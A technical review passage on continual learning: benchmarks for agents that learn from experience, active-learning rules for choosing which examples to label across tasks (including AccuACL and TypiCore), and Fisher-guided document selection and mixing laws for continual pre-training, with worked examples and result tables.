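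A learner that chose better data could score higher on this test, but its choices are limited. It can vary the share of old text and could skip pages it rates as worthless, but it can't fetch pages that the crawl missed, and the next snapshot arrives whether or not it would help. Good choices may even worsen the score on held-out web pages. A model that trained only on informative pages might predict advertisements and menus badly, and so have a higher loss, even though it had learned more about the world. The Wikipedia and Stack Exchange tests would probably be fairer to such a model.

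### Agents that learn from experience

Many of the tests published in 2026 are for agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a database or a command line. In most of them, the model's weights stay fixed, and the agent keeps its experience as text, either in the context it reads with each new task or in a separate memory. These tests therefore measure learning from experience, but not the weight updates that cause catastrophic forgetting. They are still relevant to the choice of data because an agent's actions partly determine what it sees.

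A test with a long history doesn't necessarily give the agent anything to learn. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests supply old conversations or user profiles and then ask questions about them. Success on such a test shows that the agent can find and use stored information, but usually not that it gained a new ability during the test. Gaining one would require feedback that improves the agent's later behaviour.

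*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) constructed task sequences in which partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. It compared these with naive sequences, where such reuse may not be possible, in coding, research and language reasoning. The constructed sequences showed more clearly which memory designs helped an agent learn. On the naive sequences, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. The same agent can therefore appear to learn well or hardly at all, depending on how the test designer arranged the tasks.

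Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) also built the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* around something to discover. The six tasks are fixing issues in a shared codebase, monitoring radio signals, estimating patient survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names. It has to find out, for example, that prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

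To separate learning from existing ability, they run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start every time. The normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest average possible. If a system averages 0.40 with fresh starts and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. It has captured a quarter of the improvement available to it.

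The table lists some of the scores that Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses a long history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
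| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook revised after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is clearer in the comparison with ACE than with Mem0, which produced the same gain as the whole history when both used the same model. Agents often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. None of the systems learned much in the patient survival task, although experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to find.

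The models in the table came out in February and March 2026. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still lists the same 12 systems, with a slightly different best gain of 24.1%, although other tables on the page include much newer models. Newer models probably learn more from experience. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports results from the research organisation Epoch AI on a test that uses the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

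### How much an agent can choose

In *Continual Learning Bench*, it depends on the task whether better choices of data could raise the score. In the radio task, the agent receives 90 scans, which it has no control over, and reports which channels are in use, including any that are temporarily silent. Four narrow channels start to appear only after the 30th scan, and the full set of 13 channels only after the 60th. The scoring counts all 13 from the beginning, so even an agent with perfect memory would miss some early on.

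The database task rewards good choices. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. If it uses all 15 on the first question to map the whole database, it loses at most 1 point. If the map then saves one query on each of the other 39 questions, the agent gains 39/15 = 2.6 points. Even if the map became useless after question 20, the agent would gain 19/15, or about 1.3. An agent that looks only for the answer to the present question would miss this gain. However, the designers still choose the questions and their order.

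Other tests from 2026 differ in how much control they give the agent. In *ContinualSkillBench*, the designers arrange 100 subtasks in each of five fields by increasing difficulty. The *Continual Learning Exam* simulates office work with 23,981 input files and 19 applications. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, so what it sees depends on its success, but it can't choose a different route. *SCLATE* lets both the designers and the agent schedule events on a simulated clock.

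*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents more freedom. In each task, the agent forms hypotheses about how to build a machine learning model, edits and runs code to test them, and submits a final solution, all within a fixed budget. A well-chosen experiment can help with the current task and possibly with later ones. But the agent's score also depends on its skill at modelling and programming, so a high score alone doesn't show that it chose good experiments.

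### Deciding when to update

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes software that decides every week, at each factory, whether updating a model is worthwhile. It retrains the model when performance falls below a local threshold, the equipment changes or enough new data has accumulated. It also compares incoming sensor readings with the training data to detect changes. It then tests several candidate models on past data and advances only the best.

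Retraining too early wastes computation and may give the model too few examples of the new conditions. Retraining too late leaves a bad model controlling production. A test with a fixed retraining schedule can't measure how well a system chooses when to retrain. A few industrial methods also choose which data to label. *A continual active learning approach to adapt neural networks to distribution shifts* describes one that requests human feedback only when the model is at risk of making a mistake.

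### Why designers fix the data

Giving every learner the same data is useful because it rules out the data as the reason one forgets less than another. If two learners train on different examples, one may forget less because its method is better or because its examples are easier to combine with what it already knows. In the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, changing only the labels was enough to change how much a learner forgot.

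Joint retraining also makes sense as a reference point only if every learner uses the same data. If learners collected their own examples, each would have a different reference point, and a learner that collected poor examples could easily match its own, because joint retraining on those examples would score badly too. Similarly, if agents in *Continual Learning Bench* chose their own problems, they could inflate their gain by picking the ones where experience helps most.

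Experiments on a fixed dataset are also inexpensive, and any laboratory can repeat them. Split CIFAR-100 is a reasonable tool for testing whether elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting. The objection by Jiang and colleagues applies more strongly to anyone who takes a high score on such a test as evidence that a model could keep itself up to date.

### What a test of data choice would leave open

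A test of data choice would have to let the learner decide what data to obtain, how much, in what order and when to update. The designer would still fix the budget and the exam. For the virtual assistant described by Jiang and colleagues, the test could simulate a year of online shopping in which shops open, close and redesign their pages. The learner could spend its budget on recordings from any shop, on labels or on computing. Some recordings would repeat each other, and others would be out of date or contain mistakes. At times unknown to the learner, the designer would test the assistant on the shops that users want, including new ones. The learner must not choose the exam tasks, because it could then do well by studying only the easiest shops.

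The designer could then separate the choice of data from the training method. Let $S(c, m)$ be the exam score when strategy $c$ chooses the data and method $m$ trains the model. With the same budget, the value of the strategy is

$$V = S(c, m) - S(\text{random}, m),$$

where "random" means buying recordings at random. Comparing different methods on the same purchases would show which trains best, much as existing tests do. The separation would not be perfect, because the most useful recordings depend on the model's mistakes, which depend in turn on how it has trained so far.

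Such a test would take far more work to build than Split CIFAR-100, because the designer would have to prepare a response to every request a learner could make, including many that no learner ever makes.

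## Choosing which new examples to label

The standard tests supply every example with a correct label. Outside the laboratory, unlabelled data is often plentiful and labels are expensive. A factory's sensors record readings all day, but it takes an engineer to say which of them show a fault. Active learning tries to spend a limited labelling budget on the examples that will help most. As Mundt and colleagues describe it, the work goes in a cycle:

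1. Train the model on the examples that already have labels.
2. Score each example in a larger unlabelled pool by how much the model would probably gain from its label.
3. Pay a person to label the examples with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training data and start again, until the budget runs out.

A scoring rule is useful only if it beats picking the same number of examples at random. Most experiments assume that the labeller makes no mistakes and that the unlabelled pool comes from the same source as the test data.

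### Uncertainty and diversity

The simplest rules choose examples the model is uncertain about. "Least confidence" picks the example whose most likely class has the lowest probability. "Margin" picks the one with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. "Entropy" picks the one with the highest value of $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. These rules can pick different examples. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one picture and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another. Margin picks the first picture, where the gap is zero. The other two rules pick the second, which has the lower top probability and an entropy of 1.09, compared with 0.69 for the first.

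Uncertainty rules score each example separately, so they may choose many near-copies of one difficult picture. Mundt and colleagues also report an old criticism that these rules tend to pick outliers, such as a picture too blurred for the model to learn from.

Diversity rules choose examples that differ from one another. Core-Set, a well-known one, compares examples by their features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. It repeatedly picks the pool example whose features are farthest from those of the nearest example already chosen. Another method, BADGE, combines diversity with uncertainty.

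In ordinary active learning, with one task and a labelled set that only grows, these rules tend to do better than random choice. In one comparison, *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports a final accuracy of 61.9% for random choice, 63.4% for both least confidence and margin, 64.0% for Core-Set and 64.6% for BADGE.

### A pool and a budget for every task

In active continual learning, each task has its own pool of unlabelled examples and labelling budget. As Vu, Khadivi and colleagues (2023) define the problem in *Active Continual Learning*, the learner starts each task with the model from the previous one, spends the budget over several rounds, and retrains after each round. It then moves on to the next task, keeping at most a small memory of old examples.

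Selection rules that do better than random choice on a single task often do worse than it in continual learning. Park, Park and Lee (2025), in *Active Learning for Continual Learning*, tested several such rules on Split CIFAR-100, the sequence of ten image tasks from the previous section. With plain replay and a memory of 500 pictures, random choice led to a final accuracy of 10.9%, compared with between 8.5% and 9.7% for entropy, least confidence, Core-Set and BADGE.

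*TypiCore* (Szűcs, Jacsev and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures on sensor recordings. One of its datasets, GRABMyo, contains electrical signals from arm muscles during ten hand gestures, split into five tasks. The table gives the results with plain replay; forgetting is in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy on each task just after learning it | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
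| Random | 67.7% | 24.0 | 51.3% |
| Entropy | 60.2% | 20.8 | 44.9% |
| Margin | 75.1% | 32.5 | 49.2% |
| Least confidence | 75.1% | 32.1 | 49.6% |
| Core-Set | 86.6% | 53.1 | 44.1% |

Core-Set learned each new pair of gestures far better than random choice did, then lost more than twice as much. Park and colleagues explain this kind of failure by the rules' preference for whatever the model has not met before. Examples chosen for their novelty contain little of what the old tasks depend on, so training on them does little to keep the old knowledge in place. (In a linear model, wholly unrelated data would do no harm, but real pictures and signals nearly always share some features.)

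The choice of which examples to label also affects later replay, because only labelled examples can enter the memory. Szűcs and colleagues argue that Core-Set fills the memory with atypical examples, which represent their classes poorly.

One test by Park and colleagues supports the explanation based on novelty. When Core-Set treated the old examples in memory as already chosen, accuracy fell slightly, from 27.4% to 26.5%, presumably because the rule then avoided pictures that resembled the old ones.

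Entropy failed on GRABMyo for a different reason. The model forgot less than it did with random choice, but only because it had learned less to begin with. The pattern was the same on WISDM, a dataset of everyday activities recorded by phones and watches, where accuracy just after learning was 62.5% with entropy and 79.8% with random choice. Faster forgetting is therefore only part of the problem with the usual rules. But these rules sometimes do better than random choice, as on UCI-HAR, another activity dataset, where least confidence scored 72.5% and random choice scored 67.8%.

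### Scoring a set by its Fisher information

A third family of rules scores a whole set of examples at once. These rules use Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses to measure how important each weight is. Let $F(S)$ be the Fisher matrix averaged over a candidate set $S$ of $n$ examples, and $F(U)$ the matrix averaged over the whole pool $U$.

Suppose that after training on $S$ the weights differ from the best possible ones by $\Delta$. The loss on the pool is then higher than it could be by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F(U)\Delta$, the same quadratic formula that describes forgetting. Statistical theory says how large $\Delta$ is likely to be. If the model can represent the true relationship, the covariance of the errors is about $F(S)^{-1}/n$, so training pins down a weight precisely when the chosen examples carry much information about it. Averaging over these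 errors gives an expected excess loss of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left[F(S)^{-1}F(U)\right].$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a fixed number of labels, the best set has the smallest trace. If the matrices are diagonal, with entries $s_i$ for the set and $t_i$ for the pool, the trace is $\sum_i t_i/s_i$. A set scores badly if it provides little information about a weight that matters for the pool.

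The score needs no labels, because Fisher information averages over the model's own predicted answers. In *Gone Fishing*, Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove that a close variant is exactly proportional to the expected error of a linear model with normally distributed weights and noise. For neural networks, the score is only a guide to the error. Their method, BAIT, uses the Fisher matrix of only the last layer. It adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the trace most, until it has more than it needs. It then drops the extras, choosing those whose removal raises the trace least.

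### Adding the past to the target

BAIT's target covers only the pool it is given. In continual learning that pool belongs to the new task, so weights that matter only for old tasks count for nothing. AccuACL, the method that Park and colleagues propose, replaces the target with the Fisher information of all the data seen so far. This matrix is an average over examples, so it splits exactly into a past part and a new part:

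$$F(U_{1:t}) = \lambda\,F(U_{1:t-1}) + (1-\lambda)\,F(U_t), \qquad \lambda = \frac{|U_{1:t-1}|}{|U_{1:t}|}.$$

$U_t$ is the pool for task $t$, $U_{1:t}$ is the pools for tasks 1 to $t$ combined, and the bars denote the number of examples. If the pools are the same size, past tasks have a weight of one half at the second task and nine tenths at the tenth.

An example with two weights and diagonal matrices shows how much the target matters. The old task depends only on the first weight, with information (2, 0), and the new task only on the second, with information (0, 2). The pools are equally large, so the combined target is (1, 1). The learner can label either set A, with information (0.1, 1.9), or set B, with information (1, 1).

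| Target | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, (0, 2) | 0/0.1 + 2/1.9 = 1.05 | 0/1 + 2/1 = 2 | A |
| Past and new data, (1, 1) | 1/0.1 + 1/1.9 = 10.5 | 1/1 + 1/1 = 2 | B |

A is nearly twice as good as B when judged on the new task alone. But A provides almost no information about the first weight, so training on it could leave that weight far from the value the old task needs. The combined target penalises this heavily. Training on B improves performance on the new task more slowly, but it constrains both weights.

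### How AccuACL chooses

The learner no longer has the old pools, so AccuACL estimates the past part of the target from the examples in its replay memory. The estimate becomes less noisy as the memory grows.

Like elastic weight consolidation, AccuACL keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and only for the last layer. For an example $x$, the entry for class $k$ and feature $i$ is

$$f_{k,i}(x) = p_k(1-p_k)\,h_i^2,$$

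where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $h_i$ is the value of the feature. A single pass through the network gives every entry. With 100 classes and 512 features, there are 51,200 numbers per example, whereas the full matrix for that layer would have 2.6 billion.

Searching all possible sets is still impossible with the simpler score $\sum_i t_i/s_i$, so Park and colleagues derive two properties of a good set. First, its entries $s_i$ should be large, since a larger $s_i$ always lowers the score. Second, they should be distributed similarly to the target's entries $t_i$. For a fixed overall length $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$, the best $s_i$ is proportional to the cube root of $t_i$. If one weight matters eight times as much as another, the set should contain twice as much information about it.

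For each task, AccuACL proceeds as follows:

1. Label a few randomly chosen examples from the new pool and train on them, with replay.
2. Calculate the entries $f_{k,i}$ for the examples in the memory and in the pool, and combine the two averages into a target, using the weight $\lambda$.
3. Keep the pool examples whose entries are distributed most like the target's, twice as many as the round's budget allows.
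4. Label the half of these with the greatest length.
5. Retrain on all the examples labelled so far in this task, again with replay, and return to step 2 until the budget is spent.
6. Update the memory with the newly labelled examples.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If A and B were single examples, choosing by length alone would select A (1.90 versus 1.41), while comparing them with the target (1, 1) would select B. In a test on Split CIFAR-100, choosing by length alone led to 28.4 points of forgetting, choosing by distribution alone to 20.2, and using both to 20.9. Final accuracy was similar in all three cases, at 33.0% to 33.9%.

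These shortcuts depart from the objective. Step 3 compares examples to the target itself instead of its cube root, and it judges them one by one. If the target were (1, 1), two examples with information (2, 0) and (0, 2) would make an excellent pair because their average matches it, but AccuACL could reject both because neither resembles the target on its own. The shortcuts do make AccuACL much faster than BAIT, which took 462 times as long to choose examples on the smallest dataset and ran out of memory on the other two.

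### How well it works

Park and colleagues tested AccuACL on three collections of small photographs. Besides Split CIFAR-100, they used CIFAR-10, in five tasks of two classes, and TinyImageNet, in ten tasks of twenty. In each task, the learner could label 2,000 of 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-100, 1,000 of 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 of 10,000 for TinyImageNet. They combined every selection rule with four training methods, all based on replay:

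- ER replays randomly stored old examples.
- GSS stores examples whose gradients differ from one another.
- DER++ also trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on the stored examples.
- ER-ACE limits sudden changes to the features of old classes.

On average, AccuACL's accuracy was 23.8% higher than that of the rival rules, and its forgetting was 17.0% lower. These are relative differences, not percentage points, so a rise in accuracy from 10% to 12.4% would count as about 24%. AccuACL's own accuracy was below 23.8% in more than half the settings.

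The table shows results on Split CIFAR-100 with a memory of 500 pictures.

| Rule | Accuracy, ER | Forgetting, ER | Accuracy, DER++ | Forgetting, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.9% | 63.7 | 27.6% | 38.9 |
| Entropy | 8.5% | 64.7 | 21.3% | 48.6 |
| Core-Set | 9.7% | 66.1 | 25.9% | 43.4 |
| BADGE | 9.0% | 66.4 | 24.8% | 45.6 |
| AccuACL | 14.1% | 55.8 | 30.5% | 27.0 |
| Label everything | 12.6% | 75.0 | 30.6% | 51.1 |

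AccuACL's average gain looks large partly because the usual rules did so badly. Its gain over random choice alone is roughly 10%. With ER-ACE, random choice sometimes did as well or better, for instance scoring 49.6% to AccuACL's 48.1% on CIFAR-10 with a memory of 200. AccuACL has a clearer advantage in reducing forgetting, but this comes with slower learning. In a test with DER++, its accuracy on each new task just after learning was 56.6%, compared with 65.8% for least confidence.

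AccuACL with ER also beat labelling every example, with only 40% of the labels. Park and colleagues suggest that it picks out the higher-quality examples. That can't be the whole reason, because random choice also beat full labelling in some settings, such as TinyImageNet with DER++ and a memory of 2,000, where it scored 11.3% against 10.3%. Labelling fewer examples probably reduces forgetting however they are chosen, because the learner trains on fewer new examples relative to its small memory.

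Another experiment raises a doubt about the theory. Park and colleagues had AccuACL calculate its target from all the old data instead of the memory. This reduced forgetting from 15.0 to 14.2 points but lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 33.9%, below the 35.9% achieved by random choice. They suspect that using the exact target means trying to protect weights that the small memory can't maintain through replay. If so, the memory is a useful stand-in because it contains the old examples the model will replay, and minimising the trace for all past data is not quite the right goal.

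### Retention and fast learning

The conflict between keeping old knowledge and learning quickly depends on the kind of task. Vu and colleagues combined several selection rules with several continual learning methods on two text datasets and three image datasets. For each combination, they plotted forgetting against learning speed, which they measured as the area under the curve of current-task accuracy against the number of labels.

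When the tasks were to sort news posts into a growing number of categories, no combination of methods both learned fast and forgot little. Ordinary fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation learned fast but forgot a lot, while replay learned slowly and forgot less. Some combinations did both when the task was always to judge the sentiment of product reviews and the type of product changed. The labels keep their meaning from one product to the next, so learning about one product can help with another. Several replay methods also did both on a sequence of handwritten digits, perhaps because the digits are so easy to recognize.

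Vu and colleagues also tested whether the model that chooses the examples should first be trained on earlier tasks. In sequential labelling, this model starts from the weights learned on those tasks. In independent labelling, it starts afresh for each task, and only the final training builds on earlier tasks. Sequential labelling was mostly better for the reviews. For the growing set of news categories, independent labelling with replay was better by 0.9 to 4.3 points, depending on the rule for choosing examples. A model already trained on the old categories chooses examples of what it has not yet learned, which speeds up learning of the current task but increases forgetting.

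The best rule varied too. Uncertainty rules did best on the reviews, but Vu and colleagues recommend diversity rules when new classes arrive, because a model's probabilities are unreliable for classes it has barely seen. The later Core-Set results on muscle signals show that this advice doesn't always hold.

### Typical examples and old examples

Two methods published in 2026 try to correct the preference for novelty without Fisher information. One of them, TypiCore, by Szűcs and colleagues, alternates between rounds of Core-Set and rounds of an earlier rule called TypiClust. TypiClust groups the data into clusters and picks the most typical example from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. It measures how typical an example is by the inverse of its average distance to its nearest neighbours, so an example in a crowded region scores high. These typical examples make good reminders,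 and the unusual ones that Core-Set picks cover the rest of the class.

On the muscle signals, TypiCore reached a final accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 54.9% for TypiClust and 51.3% for random choice. It also beat TypiClust by one or two points on two other datasets. On UCI-HAR, where the budget was only 1% of the data, TypiCore reached 70.7% and TypiClust 75.3%. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore comes from choosing typical examples, and the alternation adds little.

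In *ACIL* (Bhattacharya, Goswami and Chakraborty, 2026), each task starts with a small part of its data labelled, and the learner then chooses a fixed number of examples to keep in memory for the next task. ACIL divides the places in memory between new pictures and those already stored, in proportion to the number of classes in each set. With 2,000 places, eight old classes and two new ones, it would keep 1,600 old pictures and label 400 new ones. Within each class, it groups similar pictures, giving more weight to uncertain ones, and takes the picture nearest the centre of each group.

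On CIFAR-10, ACIL ended at 47%, within the 42% to 50% range of three replay methods that had labels for everything. It needed about 2,400 labels per task instead of 10,000. Random choice scored 37%, Core-Set 29% and BADGE 27%. These scores are weak evidence of how well ACIL chooses among new pictures, because random choice, Core-Set and BADGE filled the memory only with pictures from the current task. Core-Set and BADGE both scored below random choice here, and at least one of them did so on each of the six datasets.

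### Who supplies the pool

A few methods do not choose only from a ready-made pool. *cAPM* (2026) applies active continual learning to heart mapping. It chooses where doctors should next stimulate the heart and record the response, and it carries a small memory from one patient to the next. *RECALL* (2026) identifies situations where a robot-control model is uncertain and gathers new demonstrations of how to recover from them. The model learned more from these than from a matched set of demonstrations from the usual starting position, but training on the recovery demonstrations alone caused catastrophic forgetting. Replaying a broad range of old demonstrations worked best. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention earlier work in which the learner chooses which classes to get more examples from. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes language models that write new examples for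 labelling instead of picking them from a pool.

In the main tests of active continual learning, the learner chooses only which examples to label, while someone else supplies the pool of examples, the tasks and the labelling budget. If every set in the two-weight example resembled A, no selection rule could bring the score below about 10.5. Beating random choice also doesn't show that a pool was worth labelling, since the random examples come from the same pool.

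## Choosing documents for continual pre-training

Continual pre-training uses unlabelled text, so the limit is the number of tokens a developer has the budget to train on. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 45 billion tokens of medical articles and abstracts but trained their smaller model on only 4 billion. Developers therefore have to decide which documents to use and how much general text to mix in.

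### Common filters

Most filters score every document and keep those with the best scores.

| Filter | What the score measures | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Whether the document looks more like a reference set than like the rest of the pool | A set of good documents |
| Perplexity | How badly a model predicts the document | The range of scores to keep |
| Similarity | How close the document's internal representation is to that of target examples | Target examples |
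| Influence | How much training on the document would lower the loss on target examples | Target examples |

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied quality classifiers, which developers of many well-known language models have used. The developer trains a classifier to tell reference documents from ordinary web pages, then keeps the pages it rates most likely to be reference documents. An ideal classifier would give a document $x$ the score

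$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is in the reference set and in the pool. Suppose they are 0.02 and 0.01 for document A, and 0.01 and 0.001 for document B. B scores 0.91 and A only 0.67, although A is twice as typical of the reference set. The classifier favours documents that are unlike the web, which is not the same as favouring documents like the reference set.

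When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered training data more strictly, models with 350 million weights usually answered more school science questions correctly. But with two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data were worse at predicting the reference set itself than models trained on unfiltered data.

Perplexity has the same weakness as the surprise scores used for replay, since a high value can mean either new material or gibberish. A low value can mean the model has nothing left to learn from the document.

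Influence estimates use the same gradient dot product as the earlier explanation of forgetting, with target examples in place of the old data. One training step on document $x$ changes the target loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_x$, so the best documents have gradients that point in the same direction as the target's. LESS, a well-known method of this kind, compares compressed gradients.

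Scores that use more information usually take more compute. Yin and Rush's *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) ranks methods by the compute they need, from word statistics, which need no neural network, up to gradients. For one mathematics dataset, *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) reports 0.3 GPU-hours for perplexity, 0.8 for a quality rating and 4.0 for LESS. Pre-training pools are much larger. The method in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) took 192 GPU-hours to process 150 billion tokens, although the developer can reuse the result for other targets.

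### How much general text to mix in

The D-CPT law predicts the effect of the mixing ratio from small experiments. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, continued training Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights on up to 26 billion tokens. They tried nine mixtures of general text with each of six domains: code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The loss followed the formula

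$$L(N, D, r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r + \epsilon)^{\gamma}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $r$ the share of the training text that comes from the corpus being tested. The other letters are fitted constants. A developer fits the formula twice, once for the loss on domain text and once for the loss on general text. The last term falls as the share rises. The term before it makes extra tokens more valuable when more of them come from the corpus in question.

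Researchers can use the law to find the highest share of domain text that keeps forgetting within a chosen limit. Que and colleagues planned to train a model with 1.8 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and general text, and allowed the general loss to rise by at most 3%. They used the law to calculate a share of 92.4% chemistry text and a general loss of 2.9458. The measured loss was 2.9445, just under the limit of 2.9460.

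General text can also help when domain text is scarce. With 5 billion tokens of music, the law predicted that the best mixture would be 73.2% music, which means adding about 1.8 billion general tokens. The measured loss on music was 0.7309 at this share, compared with 0.7398 at 80% and 0.7486 at 20%, even though the 20% mixture contained 25 billion tokens in total. This fits Kotha and Liang's finding that some general text can help a model learn a new task.

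For a new domain, a version of the law needs only a short trial run to measure the starting loss and how fast it falls, but it is less accurate. When Que and colleagues fitted it to four domains and tested it on two others, it explained 86% of the variation in domain loss, compared with more than 97% for the ordinary law on domains it was fitted to. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) proposes another formula for finding mixtures that improve performance in the domain without harming general performance.

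Neither law distinguishes between documents within a corpus, so a developer can use them to decide how much chemistry text to include, but not which chemistry papers.

### Selecting documents by Fisher information

Zhao and colleagues select documents by how training on them would move the model. Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information to hold important weights in place during training, whereas their method uses it beforehand to choose the training text, much as AccuACL does for images. They first estimate the Fisher information $F_i$ of each weight on general text, which represents the abilities to keep. For every medical document with gradient $g$, they then calculate two reweighted gradients:

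$$a_i = \sqrt{F_i}\; g_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{F_i}}.$$

The "anchor" gradient $a$ magnifies changes to sensitive weights, which strongly affect predictions on general text, while the "frontier" gradient $b$ magnifies changes to insensitive ones. Calculating $b$ involves dividing by $F_i$, so a few weights with tiny $F_i$ would dominate. To prevent this, the method first raises every $F_i$ below the median to the median.

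The value of a set of documents $S$ is

$$f(S) = \log\det\Big(I + \beta \sum_{x \in S} a_x a_x^{\top}\Big) + \alpha \log\det\Big(I + \gamma \sum_{x \in S} b_x b_x^{\top}\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Each determinant measures a kind of volume. It is large when the gradients are long and point in many different directions.

Suppose a model has two weights whose Fisher information is 4 and ¼, the three constants are 1, and the median rule is ignored. Document P has gradient (1, 0), so training on it changes only the first, more sensitive weight. Its anchor gradient is (2, 0), its frontier gradient is (0.5, 0), and its value is log 5 + log 1.25 = 1.83. Adding a second document with the same gradient raises the value by only 0.77, while adding document Q instead, with gradient (0, 1), raises it by 1.83. The objective therefore gives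 less value to repetition, which scoring each document separately can't do.

Finding the best set exactly would take far too long, so the method reads the documents once and decides on each as it arrives:

1. Train a low-rank adapter briefly on medical text, so that its gradients carry useful information.
2. Estimate the Fisher information of the adapter's weights from 50,000 general documents.
3. Skip any medical document whose perplexity is extremely high or low.
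4. For each remaining document, calculate the two gradients and compress each to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
5. Offer the document to several growing sets with different thresholds. It joins a set if it raises that set's value by enough.
6. After the last document, train on the full set with the highest value.

In a test with 10,000 documents, this procedure reached 94.6% to 99.1% of the value found by a slower search that compares all the remaining documents before each choice.

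### Results on medical text

Zhao and colleagues trained TinyLlama-1.1B on 4 billion tokens and Llama-3.1-8B on 10 billion. The table shows the average change on medical tests and the average drop on five general tests, both in percentage points. The tests differed between the two models, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Training text | Medical gain, TinyLlama | Forgetting, TinyLlama | Medical gain, Llama | Forgetting, Llama |
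|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random medical documents | +0.2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest perplexity | −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Highest perplexity | +1.3 | 5.2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| Medical documents with replay | −2.6 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| Fisher-guided selection | +5.5 | 0.4 | +4.4 | 0.1 |

With 1 billion selected tokens, TinyLlama gained 3.0 points on the medical tests and forgot 0.6. With replay and 10 billion tokens, it lost 2.0 points on the medical tests and forgot 0.8. Selection and training together took 69 GPU-hours, compared with 271 for replay. This 3.9-fold reduction in computing is smaller than the tenfold reduction in tokens because the selector also has to process the documents it rejects.

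Replay did better than selected documents on one of TinyLlama's general tests, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. TinyLlama scored 53.8% before the update, 56.5% after it with selected documents, and 58.3% with replay. For Llama, the two methods were level. The selected documents also lowered TinyLlama's score on ARC-Easy, the school science test, by 3.1 points, but its average barely shows this forgetting because the gain on LAMBADA nearly cancelled it out.

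The tenfold saving depends on a weak comparison. Seven billion of the 10 billion replay tokens were medical, yet the model answered medical questions worse than before training. Random medical documents hardly helped either. So unselected medical text did little to improve results on these tests in any amount, at least when used to train an adapter. Because the replay run used unselected medical documents, it doesn't show how well selection and replay would work together.

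### Does the objective protect old skills?

The method is meant to find documents that do not disturb sensitive weights, but its objective rewards documents that do. By the quadratic formula for forgetting, a training step on one document raises the old loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \sum_i F_i\, g_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, \lVert a \rVert^2.$$

The squared length of the anchor gradient therefore measures predicted damage, and a longer anchor gradient raises $f(S)$. In the two-weight example, P and Q have the same value although P moves only the sensitive weight. The objective also does not depend on the sign of a gradient, since $a$ and $-a$ give the same product $aa^{\top}$, so a document that strengthens an old skill can score the same as one that undoes it.

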